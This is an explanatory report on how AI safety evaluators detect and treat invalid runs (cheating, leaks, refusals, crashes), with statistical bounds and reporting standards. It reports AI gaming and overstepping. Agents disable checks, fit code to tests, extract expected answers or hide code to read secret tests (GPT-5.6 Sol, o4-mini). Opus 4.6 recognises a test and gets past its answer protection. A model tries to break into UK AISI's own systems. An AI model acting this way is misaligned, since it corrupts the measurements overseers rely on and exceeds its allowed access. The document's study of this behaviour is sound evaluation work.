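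Anthropic did the same recheck for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model solved only five of its 11 flagged problems on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Leaks may help a weaker model more, since it can solve fewer of the affected problems unaided, but 11 problems per model are too few to show that.

The two cases of recognition barely affect the estimate of how well Opus 4.6 searches the web, but they matter because they show that it can identify a test and get past the protection on its answers. If a future model did this on hundreds of problems, its score would be meaningless.

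### The US review of cheating

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes CAISI's search of its old evaluation transcripts for cheating, which it defines as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators built it. Three model reviewers read each transcript together with the intended solution and rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were that the agent had cheated. The review counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people then checked every successful case.

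| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of runs that passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's private version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

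These rates are minimums, because the reviewers may have missed cases, and they are averages over several models. All five cases of disabling checks or fitting code to the tests came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its rate was 1.0% and the other four models' rates were zero. CAISI warns that such loopholes make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions.

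Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI tested on Cybench tried to guess the flag on at least one task, and none succeeded. Some agents edited tests, but the grader restored them before scoring. A count of successful cheating therefore reflects how well the benchmark resists cheating more than how often models try it.

Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators review transcripts for cheating, close loopholes, state the rules clearly, and agree on what agents may use in each benchmark. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI describes how it changed its own tests. Coding agents now work offline. Hacking agents can install software and visit approved sites, because a complete block would also prevent legitimate work such as reading documentation.

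CAISI also found that some of its rules had been wrong. It had forbidden agents on CVE-Bench to look up more information about the flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code. It had not told them, however, that they had to crash the server using the named flaw. CAISI now allows the download and tells agents that crashing the server any other way will count as a failure. The clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

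### What a cheating run is evidence of

CAISI suggests that evaluators discard cheating runs if they are rare, and have a judge model mark them as failures if they are common. But evaluators should choose between these treatments based on what they want to measure, however common the cheating is. Discarding a run treats the model's skill at that task as unknown, which suits a capability evaluation. Marking it as a failure measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules, which matters more to a customer.

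Evaluators also disagree about what counts as cheating. CAISI considers a pass invalid if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. UK AISI counts actions outside the task's scope or against the rules as cheating, even if they fail. Luo and colleagues call any undeserved pass "unearned", but confirm a violation only if the transcript shows how the agent exploited the test, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. In one of their examples, an agent passed despite writing the required tests in the wrong file, which makes the pass unearned but is not cheating.

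A copied answer is not evidence of skill, whether or not the model knew that copying was forbidden. The model's intent matters a great deal to a claim about its conduct, but intent is hard to judge. Two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 passes as earned or not, and agreed on 34. But both used one label for most of the passes, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect.

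The same run can therefore be invalid for one question and valid for another. For example, an agent on CVE-Bench might flood the server with data until the server stops responding.

| Question | What the run shows |
|---|---|
| Can the agent exploit the named flaw? | Nothing, because it used another method |
| Can it take this server offline? | Yes |
| Will it break an explicit rule? | Nothing under CAISI's old instructions, and yes under the new ones |

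UK AISI gives a more serious example. It accidentally set up a hacking task that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into UK AISI's own evaluation systems. This triggered a security alert but did no damage. Because the task was impossible, the run is invalid as a capability test, but it still shows what the model did when it couldn't succeed legitimately.

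Discarding these runs would understate the danger if real attackers could use the same shortcuts. CAISI's definition of a leak suggests asking whether the shortcut would exist outside the test. An attacker can download a program's source code, but can't look up a walkthrough for a target that nobody has broken into before. A model that defeats the test's own security has shown hacking skill, perhaps more than the task required. Evaluators should report that skill separately instead of counting it as success at the task.

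One observation shows that a model can cheat, but not how often. Luo and colleagues studied 3,810 passing runs and compared models on tasks that all of them had passed, counting a task as a violation if any passing attempt cheated. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, the violation rate was 24% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5, and 11% for Claude Fable 5.1.

A small part of that fall comes from the method, because a model that stops cheating may fail the task, which removes the task from the comparison. The effect is small because Fable 5's rate was 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 had also passed. The models also may not have had the same access to the web or to code histories, and Luo and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to better alignment.

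To measure a tendency to cheat, evaluators need to know how many chances each model had. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of benchmark tasks, in which the tests contradict the instructions, so every pass is a violation. CAISI reports that some leading models cheated in most cases. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants shortcuts in games and uses software to detect when a model takes one. Both designs are meant to measure cheating, so a run in which the model cheats is valid. In an ordinary capability test, a run without cheating may mean only that the agent never found a shortcut, so evaluators can't count it as restraint.

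## How dropping or counting invalid runs changes the result

After evaluators find the invalid runs, they have to decide how to treat them in the result. Most either drop them or count them as failures. Each choice assumes something about what the model would have done if the runs had worked, and a different assumption can change the conclusion.

### How large the error is

Suppose an evaluator runs the imaginary hacking evaluation 200 times. The model succeeds in 20 runs and fails in 120, and the other 60 are invalid. Counting the invalid runs as failures gives a success rate of 20 out of 200, or 10%. Dropping them gives 20 out of 140, or 14.3%.

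Let *m* be the share of runs that are invalid, *p_v* the success rate in the valid runs, and *p_i* the rate that the invalid runs would have shown if nothing had gone wrong. The true rate for all the planned runs is

*p* = (1 − *m*) × *p_v* + *m* × *p_i*.

An evaluator who drops the invalid runs reports *p_v*, which differs from the true rate by

*p_v* − *p* = *m* × (*p_v* − *p_i*).

An evaluator who counts invalid runs as failures reports (1 − *m*) × *p_v*, and the error is −*m* × *p_i*. The same formulas apply to a propensity evaluation, with misconduct in place of success.

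Dropping the invalid runs gives the right rate if they would have succeeded as often as the valid ones. Otherwise, it can make the rate too high or too low. Counting them as failures gives the right rate only if none of them would have succeeded, and makes it too low otherwise. If half of the 60 invalid runs would have succeeded, the true rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%, and both methods give a rate that is much too low. Counting them as failures is more accurate than dropping them only if the invalid runs would have succeeded less than half as often as the valid ones, which here means fewer than five of the 60.

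The error goes the other way when the invalid runs are passes that came from a leaked answer. Counting them as successes makes the rate too high by *m* × (1 − *p_i*).

Nobody observes *p_i*, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting those two values into the formula for the true rate gives worst-case bounds of (1 − *m*) × *p_v* and (1 − *m*) × *p_v* + *m*. These bounds are always *m* apart, so only a smaller share of invalid runs narrows them. In the example they are 10% and 40%. Ten times as many runs with the same share of invalid ones would reduce the error due to chance but give the same bounds.

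If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 25%, the evaluator can't tell from these 200 runs whether the promise applies. If the threshold is 50%, the invalid runs don't affect the answer, because even the upper bound is below 50%. The evaluator can also use the bounds to work out how much coverage a decision needs. With 20 successes and 29 invalid runs, the upper bound would be 24.5%, so coverage would have to be at least 85.5% to show that the success rate over all 200 runs is below 25% without assuming anything about the invalid ones.

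### Rankings that change with the treatment

The treatment of invalid runs can also decide which of two models looks more dangerous. Suppose evaluators plan 100 runs for each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 30 | 24 |
| Valid runs | 100 | 60 |
| Rate with invalid runs counted as failures | 30% | 24% |
| Rate with invalid runs dropped | 30% | 40% |
| Worst-case bounds | 30% | 24% to 64% |

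Model A ranks above model B if the evaluators count invalid runs as failures, but below it if they drop them. Model B would overtake model A if more than 6 of its 40 invalid runs (15%) had succeeded, and it succeeded in 40% of its valid runs. So calling model B less capable requires a reason to think that its invalid runs would have gone much worse than its valid ones, for example that it refused only the hardest tasks.

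When both models have invalid runs, the uncertainties add up. If 10% of each model's runs are invalid, the worst-case bounds on the difference between the models are 20 points wide, which is more than many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

### When nothing happened

Invalid runs are hardest to notice when the agent never misbehaves in the valid ones. Its measured rate of misconduct is then 0% whether the evaluators drop the invalid runs or count them as clean, and only the upper limit on the true rate changes.

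If *n* independent runs are all clean, the 95% upper limit, calculated as for the sabotage tests, is roughly 3/*n*, or about 1% for 300 runs. If 100 of those runs were invalid, the limit for runs like the other 200 is about 1.5%.

The limit for all 300 planned runs depends on how often the agent would have misbehaved in the 100 invalid ones.

| Assumed rate of misconduct in the invalid runs | Upper limit for all planned runs |
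|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 1.5%, the limit for the valid runs | 1.5% |
| 10% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 17.7% |
| 100% | 34.3% |

The first row gives the same limit as 300 valid clean runs. An evaluator who reports "no misconduct in 300 runs" is therefore assuming that the agent would have committed no misconduct in any of the invalid runs. The last row is an extreme case, but the 10% row isn't, because agents may well break down or refuse in the situations that tempt them most.

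### Why runs go missing

Whether dropping invalid runs is safe depends on why they are missing. Statisticians use three terms for this.

Results are missing completely at random if the chance of losing a run doesn't depend on the task, the model or what the result would have been. A power cut that stops all runs in progress nearly meets this condition, although it is more likely to hit long runs. When results are missing completely at random, the lost runs would have had the same results on average as the others, so dropping them makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

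Statisticians call results "missing at random" if the chance of losing a run depends only on things the evaluators recorded. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 runs on easy tasks. On hard tasks, it refuses 60 of 100 runs and passes 4 of the other 40. Dropping the refusals gives a pass rate of 54 out of 140, or 39%, because easy tasks make up most of the remaining runs. If the refused runs would have passed at the same rate as the other hard runs, the evaluators can correct this by averaging the two pass rates, 50% and 10%, to get 30%.

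Results are "missing not at random" if the chance of losing a run depends on what its result would have been, even among runs of the same task. For example, if a filter blocks any message that contains a working attack, the blocked runs are the ones in which the model was about to succeed, and reweighting the other runs cannot recover their results.

Refused runs are rarely missing completely at random, because models refuse in response to the task's content. In UK AISI's sabotage tests, for example, refusals depended mostly on the purpose of the research. Evaluators can correct for the topic if it alone explains the refusals, but not if the model is also more likely to refuse after it has worked out how to do the harm.

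Evaluators can test whether results are missing completely at random by comparing the share of invalid runs across tasks, models or versions of a test. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) made this comparison in a study of models that judge many items in one conversation. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgements that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The earlier judgements shifted the answers by about five percentage points on average, a standardised effect (the average shift divided by the spread of the shifts) of −0.17.

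Temkit's software could not find a "yes" or "no" in 7.09% of the 84,088 responses. This share was 9.71% in fresh conversations, 6.29% after mostly "no" answers, 7.38% after mostly "yes" answers and 6.96% after an even split. If the type of conversation had no effect, differences this large would have a probability of less than 1 in 10^20, so the answers were not missing completely at random.

Temkit then calculated bounds by filling in every missing answer in the way that shrank the effect most, and then in the way that increased it most. The effect ranged from −0.025 to −0.32 without changing direction. Temkit concludes that the finding is robust to most plausible explanations for the missing answers but that its exact size is uncertain. However, chance alone could easily produce an effect of −0.025, because by Temkit's own estimate the 8,387 scores behind the effect hold about as much information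 as 870 independent ones.

The two models with the most missing answers often replied with phrases such as "This depends on". That suggests they were unsure, and history had about twice as much effect on items a model was unsure about. So dropping these answers may have made the effect look smaller than it was. Comparing the shares of missing answers can show that they are not missing completely at random, but no test on the observed answers alone can show whether the missing ones would have been different.

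### Dropping runs because of what the model did

When evaluators compare two versions of a test, dropping runs because of what the model did after seeing its version can undo the benefit of random assignment.

Political scientists have warned about the same mistake in survey experiments. Researchers often show different texts to different groups, ask a question to check that people paid attention, and drop those who answer wrongly. If one text is duller than the other, more of the uninterested people who read it fail the check. The remaining people in the two groups then differ in how interested they are, so their opinions can differ even if neither text changed anyone's mind.

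Suppose evaluators use the imaginary bookkeeping agent to test whether a long accounting policy prevents more misconduct than a short one, with 100 runs for each policy. In each group, the agent works carefully in 60 runs and hides the loss in 6 of them. It works carelessly in the other 40 and hides the loss in 12 of those. The true rate of misconduct is 18% in both groups, so the length of the policy makes no difference.

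After each run, the evaluators ask the agent what the policy said and drop the runs in which it answers wrongly. With the short policy, the agent always answers correctly, so they keep all 100 runs and find a misconduct rate of 18%. With the long policy, it answers correctly only in the careful runs, so they keep 60 and find misconduct in 6, or 10%. They conclude that the long policy prevents nearly half of the misconduct, but the rate fell only because they dropped the careless runs.

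The same thing can happen when the model refuses. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 model judges give the same verdict when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. In one task, the judges had to choose which of two passages about COVID-19 was more relevant to a query. Given identical prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the calls, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

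Bellibatlu and colleagues left refusals out of the main score because a judge that refuses hasn't given two conflicting verdicts. They also rejected treating a refusal as a third verdict, since a judge that refused everything would then get a perfect score for consistency. But they point out that a new wording can change whether a judge answers at all. Comparing only the answered pairs therefore means selecting on an outcome of the experiment.

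Two checks measured how much the unanswered items mattered. The first compared the three Claude judges only on the 187 of 250 items that all of them had answered under both wordings. The results changed by less than 0.01, so answering different items did not explain the differences between the judges. The second calculated worst-case bounds for Sonnet, allowing for any verdicts it might have given on the items it refused. Its published agreement score was 0.584, where 1 means that the verdict never changed, and the bounds ran from 0.486 to 0.746. The first check can't replace the second, because it uses only answered items and so provides no information about the refused ones.

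Counting the refusals as unreadable answers would have caused a different mistake, overstating how often Sonnet failed to follow the required format. Of Sonnet's 1,000 calls on this task, 249 ended in a refusal and 168 in an answer the software could not read. Combining the two would give a failure rate of 42%, but the rate among calls Sonnet attempted was 22%.

Evaluators can avoid much of this bias by checking each run's validity before the versions differ. For example, they could ask the bookkeeping agent about a part of the instructions that both groups share. If a check has to come later, they can keep every run in the main comparison and report how many runs failed the check under each version. A comparison between models has no such earlier point, because the model affects everything in the run.

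### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much the result can depend on whether invalid runs are dropped or counted. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in much less time.

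METR estimates the length of each task by timing people or, if no suitable times are available, by asking experts. It runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In an account of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

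Few of the suite's 228 tasks are long enough to test the strongest models. METR estimates that 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but it has measured human times for only 5 of those. None is longer than 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with detected cheating.

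| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks, and the top of the interval for dropped runs is more than five years at 2,000 working hours a year.

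#### Why dropping the runs made the estimate so uncertain

Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Under the formula for the curve, the information that one run provides about the logarithm of the horizon is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's chance of success. A run provides the most information when *P* is 50%, about 13 times as much as when *P* is 98%. A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so most of the information about its horizon comes from the few long ones.

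A simplified example shows how the curve magnifies the uncertainty. Suppose a model passes 90% of its runs on one-hour tasks. In ten runs on 16-hour tasks, it passes four without cheating, fails three and cheats in three. Fitting the curve through the two pass rates gives three different horizons, depending on whether the cheating runs are counted as passes, counted as failures or dropped.

| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Pass rate at 16 hours | 50% time horizon |
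|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40% | 10 hours |
| Dropped | 57% | 24 hours |
| Successes | 70% | 91 hours |

The pass rate varies by less than a factor of two, but the horizon varies by a factor of nine. If the pass rate on the longest tasks is still above 50%, the curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, where there are no data to check it.

Real estimates are also sensitive to a handful of tasks. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of the drop came from a few research tasks on which the model had done very well, apparently without cheating.

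The figures of 11.3 and 270 hours are not guaranteed bounds on the time horizon, because it is estimated from a fitted curve. Turning a failure into a success always raises a pass rate, but it can lower a time horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could then fall more steeply. Evaluators who use a fitted measure therefore need to try different combinations of outcomes for the invalid runs, as well as counting them all as failures and all as successes. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success in all three treatments.

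#### What METR could still conclude

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. The 11.3-hour figure may be a fair estimate of how well the model works within the rules, but using it to measure ability means assuming that the model would have failed every task on which it cheated. Using the 270-hour figure means assuming that the model could have done all of those tasks honestly. Using the 71-hour figure means assuming that the cheating runs would have gone as predicted by the curve fitted to the other runs. If the model cheated mainly when it was stuck, the 71-hour figure is too high.

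METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on these is reasonable when a measurement fails, but they are weaker evidence than a working test would have provided. Extrapolating from the trend can't detect a model that departs from it, which is one of the things safety evaluations are supposed to do.

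METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but evaluators must still decide how to count a run in which the model cheated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

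#### Dropped attempts by people

The human side of the measure has a similar problem, because METR bases a task's length on the people who completed it and leaves out those who tried and failed. Many of those who failed would presumably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for these failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

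The speed of progress hardly changed, with the doubling time of horizons moving by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Dropping data distorts a trend less when it shifts every model's results by a similar proportion. Dropping runs that involve cheating doesn't meet that condition, because some models cheat much more than others.

### Are worst-case bounds too wide to use?

A common objection to worst-case bounds is that they include absurd possibilities. A model that succeeded in 14% of its valid runs would probably not have succeeded in all of the invalid ones. Temkit calls both ends of the range in *AMEL* implausible for a similar reason. If evaluators always insisted on such bounds, a moderate number of broken runs would prevent them from concluding anything.

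Sometimes the extreme is plausible, though. If a filter blocks runs at the moment the model produces a working attack, nearly all the blocked runs would have succeeded. Bellibatlu and colleagues also defend their wide bounds for Sonnet by arguing that a single figure would depend on an assumption nobody can check. And when few runs are missing or the result is far from the threshold, the bounds can still settle a question without any assumptions.

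When the bounds are too wide, evaluators can narrow them with a stated assumption. In the example with 200 runs, the assumption makes a large difference.

| Assumption about the 60 invalid runs | Success rate in all 200 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 10% to 40% |
| They would have gone at least as well as the valid runs | 14.3% to 40% |
| They would have gone no better than the valid runs | 10% to 14.3% |
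| Their success rate would have been between half and twice that of the valid runs | 12.1% to 18.6% |
| They would have gone like the valid runs | 14.3% |

Evaluators should give a reason for each assumption about how the invalid runs would have gone. If the runs crashed because the agent had started a program that used up the memory, they might well have gone worse than the others had they finished. If the model refused after it had found the security flaw, they would probably have gone better. Evaluators should choose the assumption, like the rule for invalid runs, before they see the results.

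Evaluators can also calculate how often the invalid runs would have had to succeed to change the decision. To reach the 25% threshold, half of the 60 invalid runs would have had to succeed, which is three and a half times the success rate in the valid runs. Readers can then judge whether that is believable without having to accept the evaluators' best guess.

Statistical models can also fill in missing results. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty from the available answers. Such estimates could be used to predict the result of a refused question, but only if the refusal itself carries no further information about that result.

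Time horizons also depend on the shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing horizons with plots that let readers check the fit, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

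Repeating some of the invalid runs is better than relying on any of these assumptions. Suppose the evaluators repair the fault behind the 60 invalid runs and repeat 30 of them, chosen at random. If the model succeeds in 9, its success rate in the invalid runs is probably between 17% and 48%, which puts the rate for all 200 runs between 15% and 24%. The upper end of that range is just below the threshold, before allowing for chance in the valid runs. The repeated runs have to be a random sample, because picking the ones that are easiest to repair would introduce a new selection bias.

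For GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent would be to repeat the affected tasks with the shortcuts removed. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the tasks' exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might also produce some valid runs. If the model cheated again on the long tasks, its time horizon would remain unknown.

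## Reporting invalid runs and withholding a verdict

Most readers of a safety evaluation see only a score in the developer's report on the model, called a system card, not the transcripts. Unless the evaluators publish the counts behind the score, readers can't tell how many runs were invalid or recalculate the score under a different assumption about those runs.

### One evaluation in one table

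Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in more than 25% of the runs in a hacking evaluation. The evaluation has 40 tasks, half attacks on websites and half attacks on company networks. The evaluators run each task five times with the new model and five times with its predecessor. They want to measure ability, so their protocol treats refusals as invalid. It also allows one retry after a dropped connection.

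| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs planned | 200 | 200 |
| Runs started | 200 | 196 |
| Retried after a dropped connection | 9 (8 recovered) | 18 (12 recovered) |
| Invalid: never started | 0 | 4 |
| Invalid: connection failed twice | 1 | 6 |
| Invalid: refusal | 3 | 22 |
| Invalid: leaked answer | 2 | 4 |
| **Valid and scored** | **194** | **164** |
| Coverage, website tasks | 98% | 96% |
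| Coverage, network tasks | 96% | 68% |
| Reference solution passes (positive control) | 40 of 40 tasks | 40 of 40 tasks |
| Do-nothing agent passes (negative control) | 0 of 40 tasks | 0 of 40 tasks |
| Successes in valid runs | 20 | 30 |
| Success rate, invalid runs counted as failures | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Success rate, invalid runs dropped | 10.3% | 18.3% |
| Worst-case bounds | 10% to 13% | 15% to 33% |
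| **Verdict on "no more than 25%"** | **Supported** | **No measurement** |

The old model would have scored 13% even if all six of its invalid runs had succeeded, so its verdict doesn't depend on how the evaluators treat those runs. The new model's bounds lie on both sides of the threshold.

Readers of a shorter report could easily have missed this. If the evaluators had published only the new model's success rate in valid runs, with the usual 95% interval, readers would have seen 18.3% and a range of about 12% to 24%. The whole range is below the threshold, but it accounts only for chance, not for the 36 missing results.

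The chance that those 36 missing runs would have pushed the rate above 25% depends on why they are missing. 21 of them would have had to succeed, which seems unlikely if they resemble the valid runs, where the model succeeds 18% of the time. But suppose the transcripts show that in 17 of the 22 refusals, the model had already found the security flaw and then declined to use it. If those 17 runs would otherwise have succeeded, only 4 of the other 19 would have had to succeed as well, and that rate of 21% is close to the model's rate in valid runs.

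The verdict row includes a claim because the same evaluation can support one claim and leave another unresolved. The 30 successes prove that the new model can break into some of these servers, whatever happened in the other runs.

### What medical research reports include

Medical researchers have had to report incomplete experiments for much longer. CONSORT, a reporting standard for randomised trials, includes a flow diagram that shows how many people the researchers assessed, how many they assigned to each group, how many dropped out and why, and how many they analysed. The diagram has a branch for each group, so readers can see at once if one treatment lost far more people than the other. The first half of the table above does the same for the two models. Evaluators need an extra row for retries because a run is easier to repeat than a patient's participation in a trial.

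Under STARD, the corresponding standard for studies of diagnostic tests, researchers should report how they handled indeterminate and missing results. Suppose a test gives 72 positive, 8 negative and 20 indeterminate results in 100 people who have a disease. It detects 90% of cases if the researchers drop the indeterminate results and 72% if they count them as missed cases. The lower figure is the chance that a patient with the disease will get a positive result from taking the test once.

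STARD also applies this rule to the reference standard, the method that establishes who has the disease. In an AI evaluation, the grader and its answer key are the reference standard, so a report should count unreadable grader verdicts and disputed answers separately from the model's failures.

### What AI standards ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for how model reports describe tests of chemical and biological skills, after consulting 23 experts. They cite CONSORT as an example of what a reporting standard can do for a young field. One problem they identify is that readers often can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak model, poor prompting or safeguards that the evaluators left on.

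Several questions in STREAM's summary checklist would help with that. They cover the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, measures of uncertainty and results under alternative conditions. They also cover which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, whether the developer registered those criteria in advance, and whether anyone notably disagreed about the interpretation.

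The summary checklist has no question about how many runs were invalid. The developer in the example could truthfully answer "200" to the question about the number of runs and never mention the 22 refusals. One more question would close this gap by having developers report how many planned runs gave no valid score, why, and how they treated those runs in the headline figure. The answer could go next to STREAM's question about alternative conditions, since each treatment of the invalid runs gives a different score.

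McCaslin and colleagues emphasise that STREAM's criteria assess how well an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is. A developer could meet every criterion while describing a test that measured nothing, although the detail reported would give readers a better chance of noticing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard, partly to learn which recommendations developers would find hard to follow.

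In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft voluntary guide from CAISI, which is part of NIST. The notice says that consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". According to Executive Gov, the draft advises evaluators to report uncertainty and qualify their claims. Both are useful, but a statement of uncertainty can mislead if it leaves out the invalid runs, as the range of 12% to 24% shows.

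NAAIMES (2026), the international network that earlier advised evaluators on debugging, does not cover how to interpret results in its guidance. It also refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents, such as scaffold design, but notes that many of its practices apply to agents too.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A run with a dead terminal lacks internal validity, so a company that scored such runs as failures would have trouble showing that it had met the code. Under the code, companies should also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin should account for evaluations that underestimate a model. The more invalid runs there are, the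 larger this margin should be.

### A vocabulary for missing evidence

If a report allows only "safe" and "unsafe", evaluators have to record an evaluation that measured nothing as one or the other. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes four statuses for each claim about an AI system. The examples in the table come from the imaginary hacking evaluation.

| Status | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
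| Supported (bounded) | Adequate evidence supports the claim for the stated versions, conditions and period | The old model succeeds in no more than 25% of runs |
| Refuted | Admissible evidence shows a violation | The new model can't break into any of the servers |
| Unresolved | The evidence, its coverage, its validity or its independence is inadequate | The new model succeeds in no more than 25% of runs |
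| Not applicable | A documented reason explains why the claim doesn't arise | A claim about a filter, for a product without one |

Before testing a claim about a rate, evaluators have to set the maximum acceptable rate. The claim counts as supported only if the upper confidence limit is at or below that maximum.

Srivastava illustrates the rule with an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. One claim is that a check on the company's server rejects refunds above a set amount, whatever the agent tries. No forbidden refund goes through in 25 forced attempts, but the upper limit on the failure rate is 13.7%, above the maximum of 10%, so the claim is Unresolved. After the company adds an independent authorisation service, a separate team makes 60 attempts. None succeeds, the upper limit falls to 6.0%, and the claim becomes Supported.

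The choice of confidence limit can change the status. In a separate list of sample sizes, Srivastava uses a one-sided 95% limit, under which 29 clean attempts are enough for a maximum rate of 10%. The refund example uses the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which requires 36. An evaluator with 30 clean attempts could therefore report either Supported or Unresolved, so the protocol has to specify the type of limit as well as the maximum rate.

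"Unresolved" also covers problems that need different fixes. The 25 refund attempts ran properly, and the company only needed more of them. If the test server had been disconnected, another thousand attempts would have added nothing. Evaluators who use the term should state whether a claim is unresolved because there was too little data or because the test failed.

R-BED keeps the test result, the status of the claim and the deployment decision in separate records, which makes it harder to treat a clean score as permission to release a system without judging the evidence. Eight rules connect the records. One bars a company from fully deploying a system while a claim tied to a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. Another requires the remaining risk to be reported as an upper limit or an explicit abstention, never silently as zero.

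In the refund example, the successful retest doesn't lead to full deployment, because nobody has evidence from realistic use that the agent never completes an unauthorised refund. The company may run a pilot on 5% of customer requests for 30 days. Srivastava says the 5% cap limits only the scale of any harm. The pilot also depends on tested controls outside the model that block the dangerous actions.

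If the company makes a major change to the model, evidence that depends critically on the old version becomes invalid, and the claim it supported returns to Unresolved. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether these rules improve decisions, and that a system can satisfy all of them and still be unsafe if the underlying tests were poor.

### How evaluators have stated their limits

#### The o1 models in 2024

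Evaluators were publishing partial verdicts before such vocabularies existed. In 2024, METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, on tasks involving autonomy and AI research. METR found that they did no better than the best public model it had already evaluated, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". The comparison was clear, but it didn't settle how capable the models could become when other people used them, which is the question that matters most for safety.

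METR's reasons were that the models seemed strong at reasoning and planning, that a little work on the scaffold had improved their performance substantially, and that many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR called such failures "spurious". A METR staff member later explained that the category was broad and included problems that small changes to the scaffold would not solve. The staff member estimated that about half of the spurious failures in experiments with earlier models took little effort to fix.

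Suppose an agent passes 30 of 100 runs, and evaluators class 40 of its 70 failures as spurious. If they can easily fix half of those 40, and every repaired run then passes, the pass rate rises to 50%. If someone with more time fixes all 40, it could reach 70%. Both figures are upper limits for these runs, because some repaired runs would fail for other reasons. Even so, a score of 30% is a poor guide to what a determined user could achieve.

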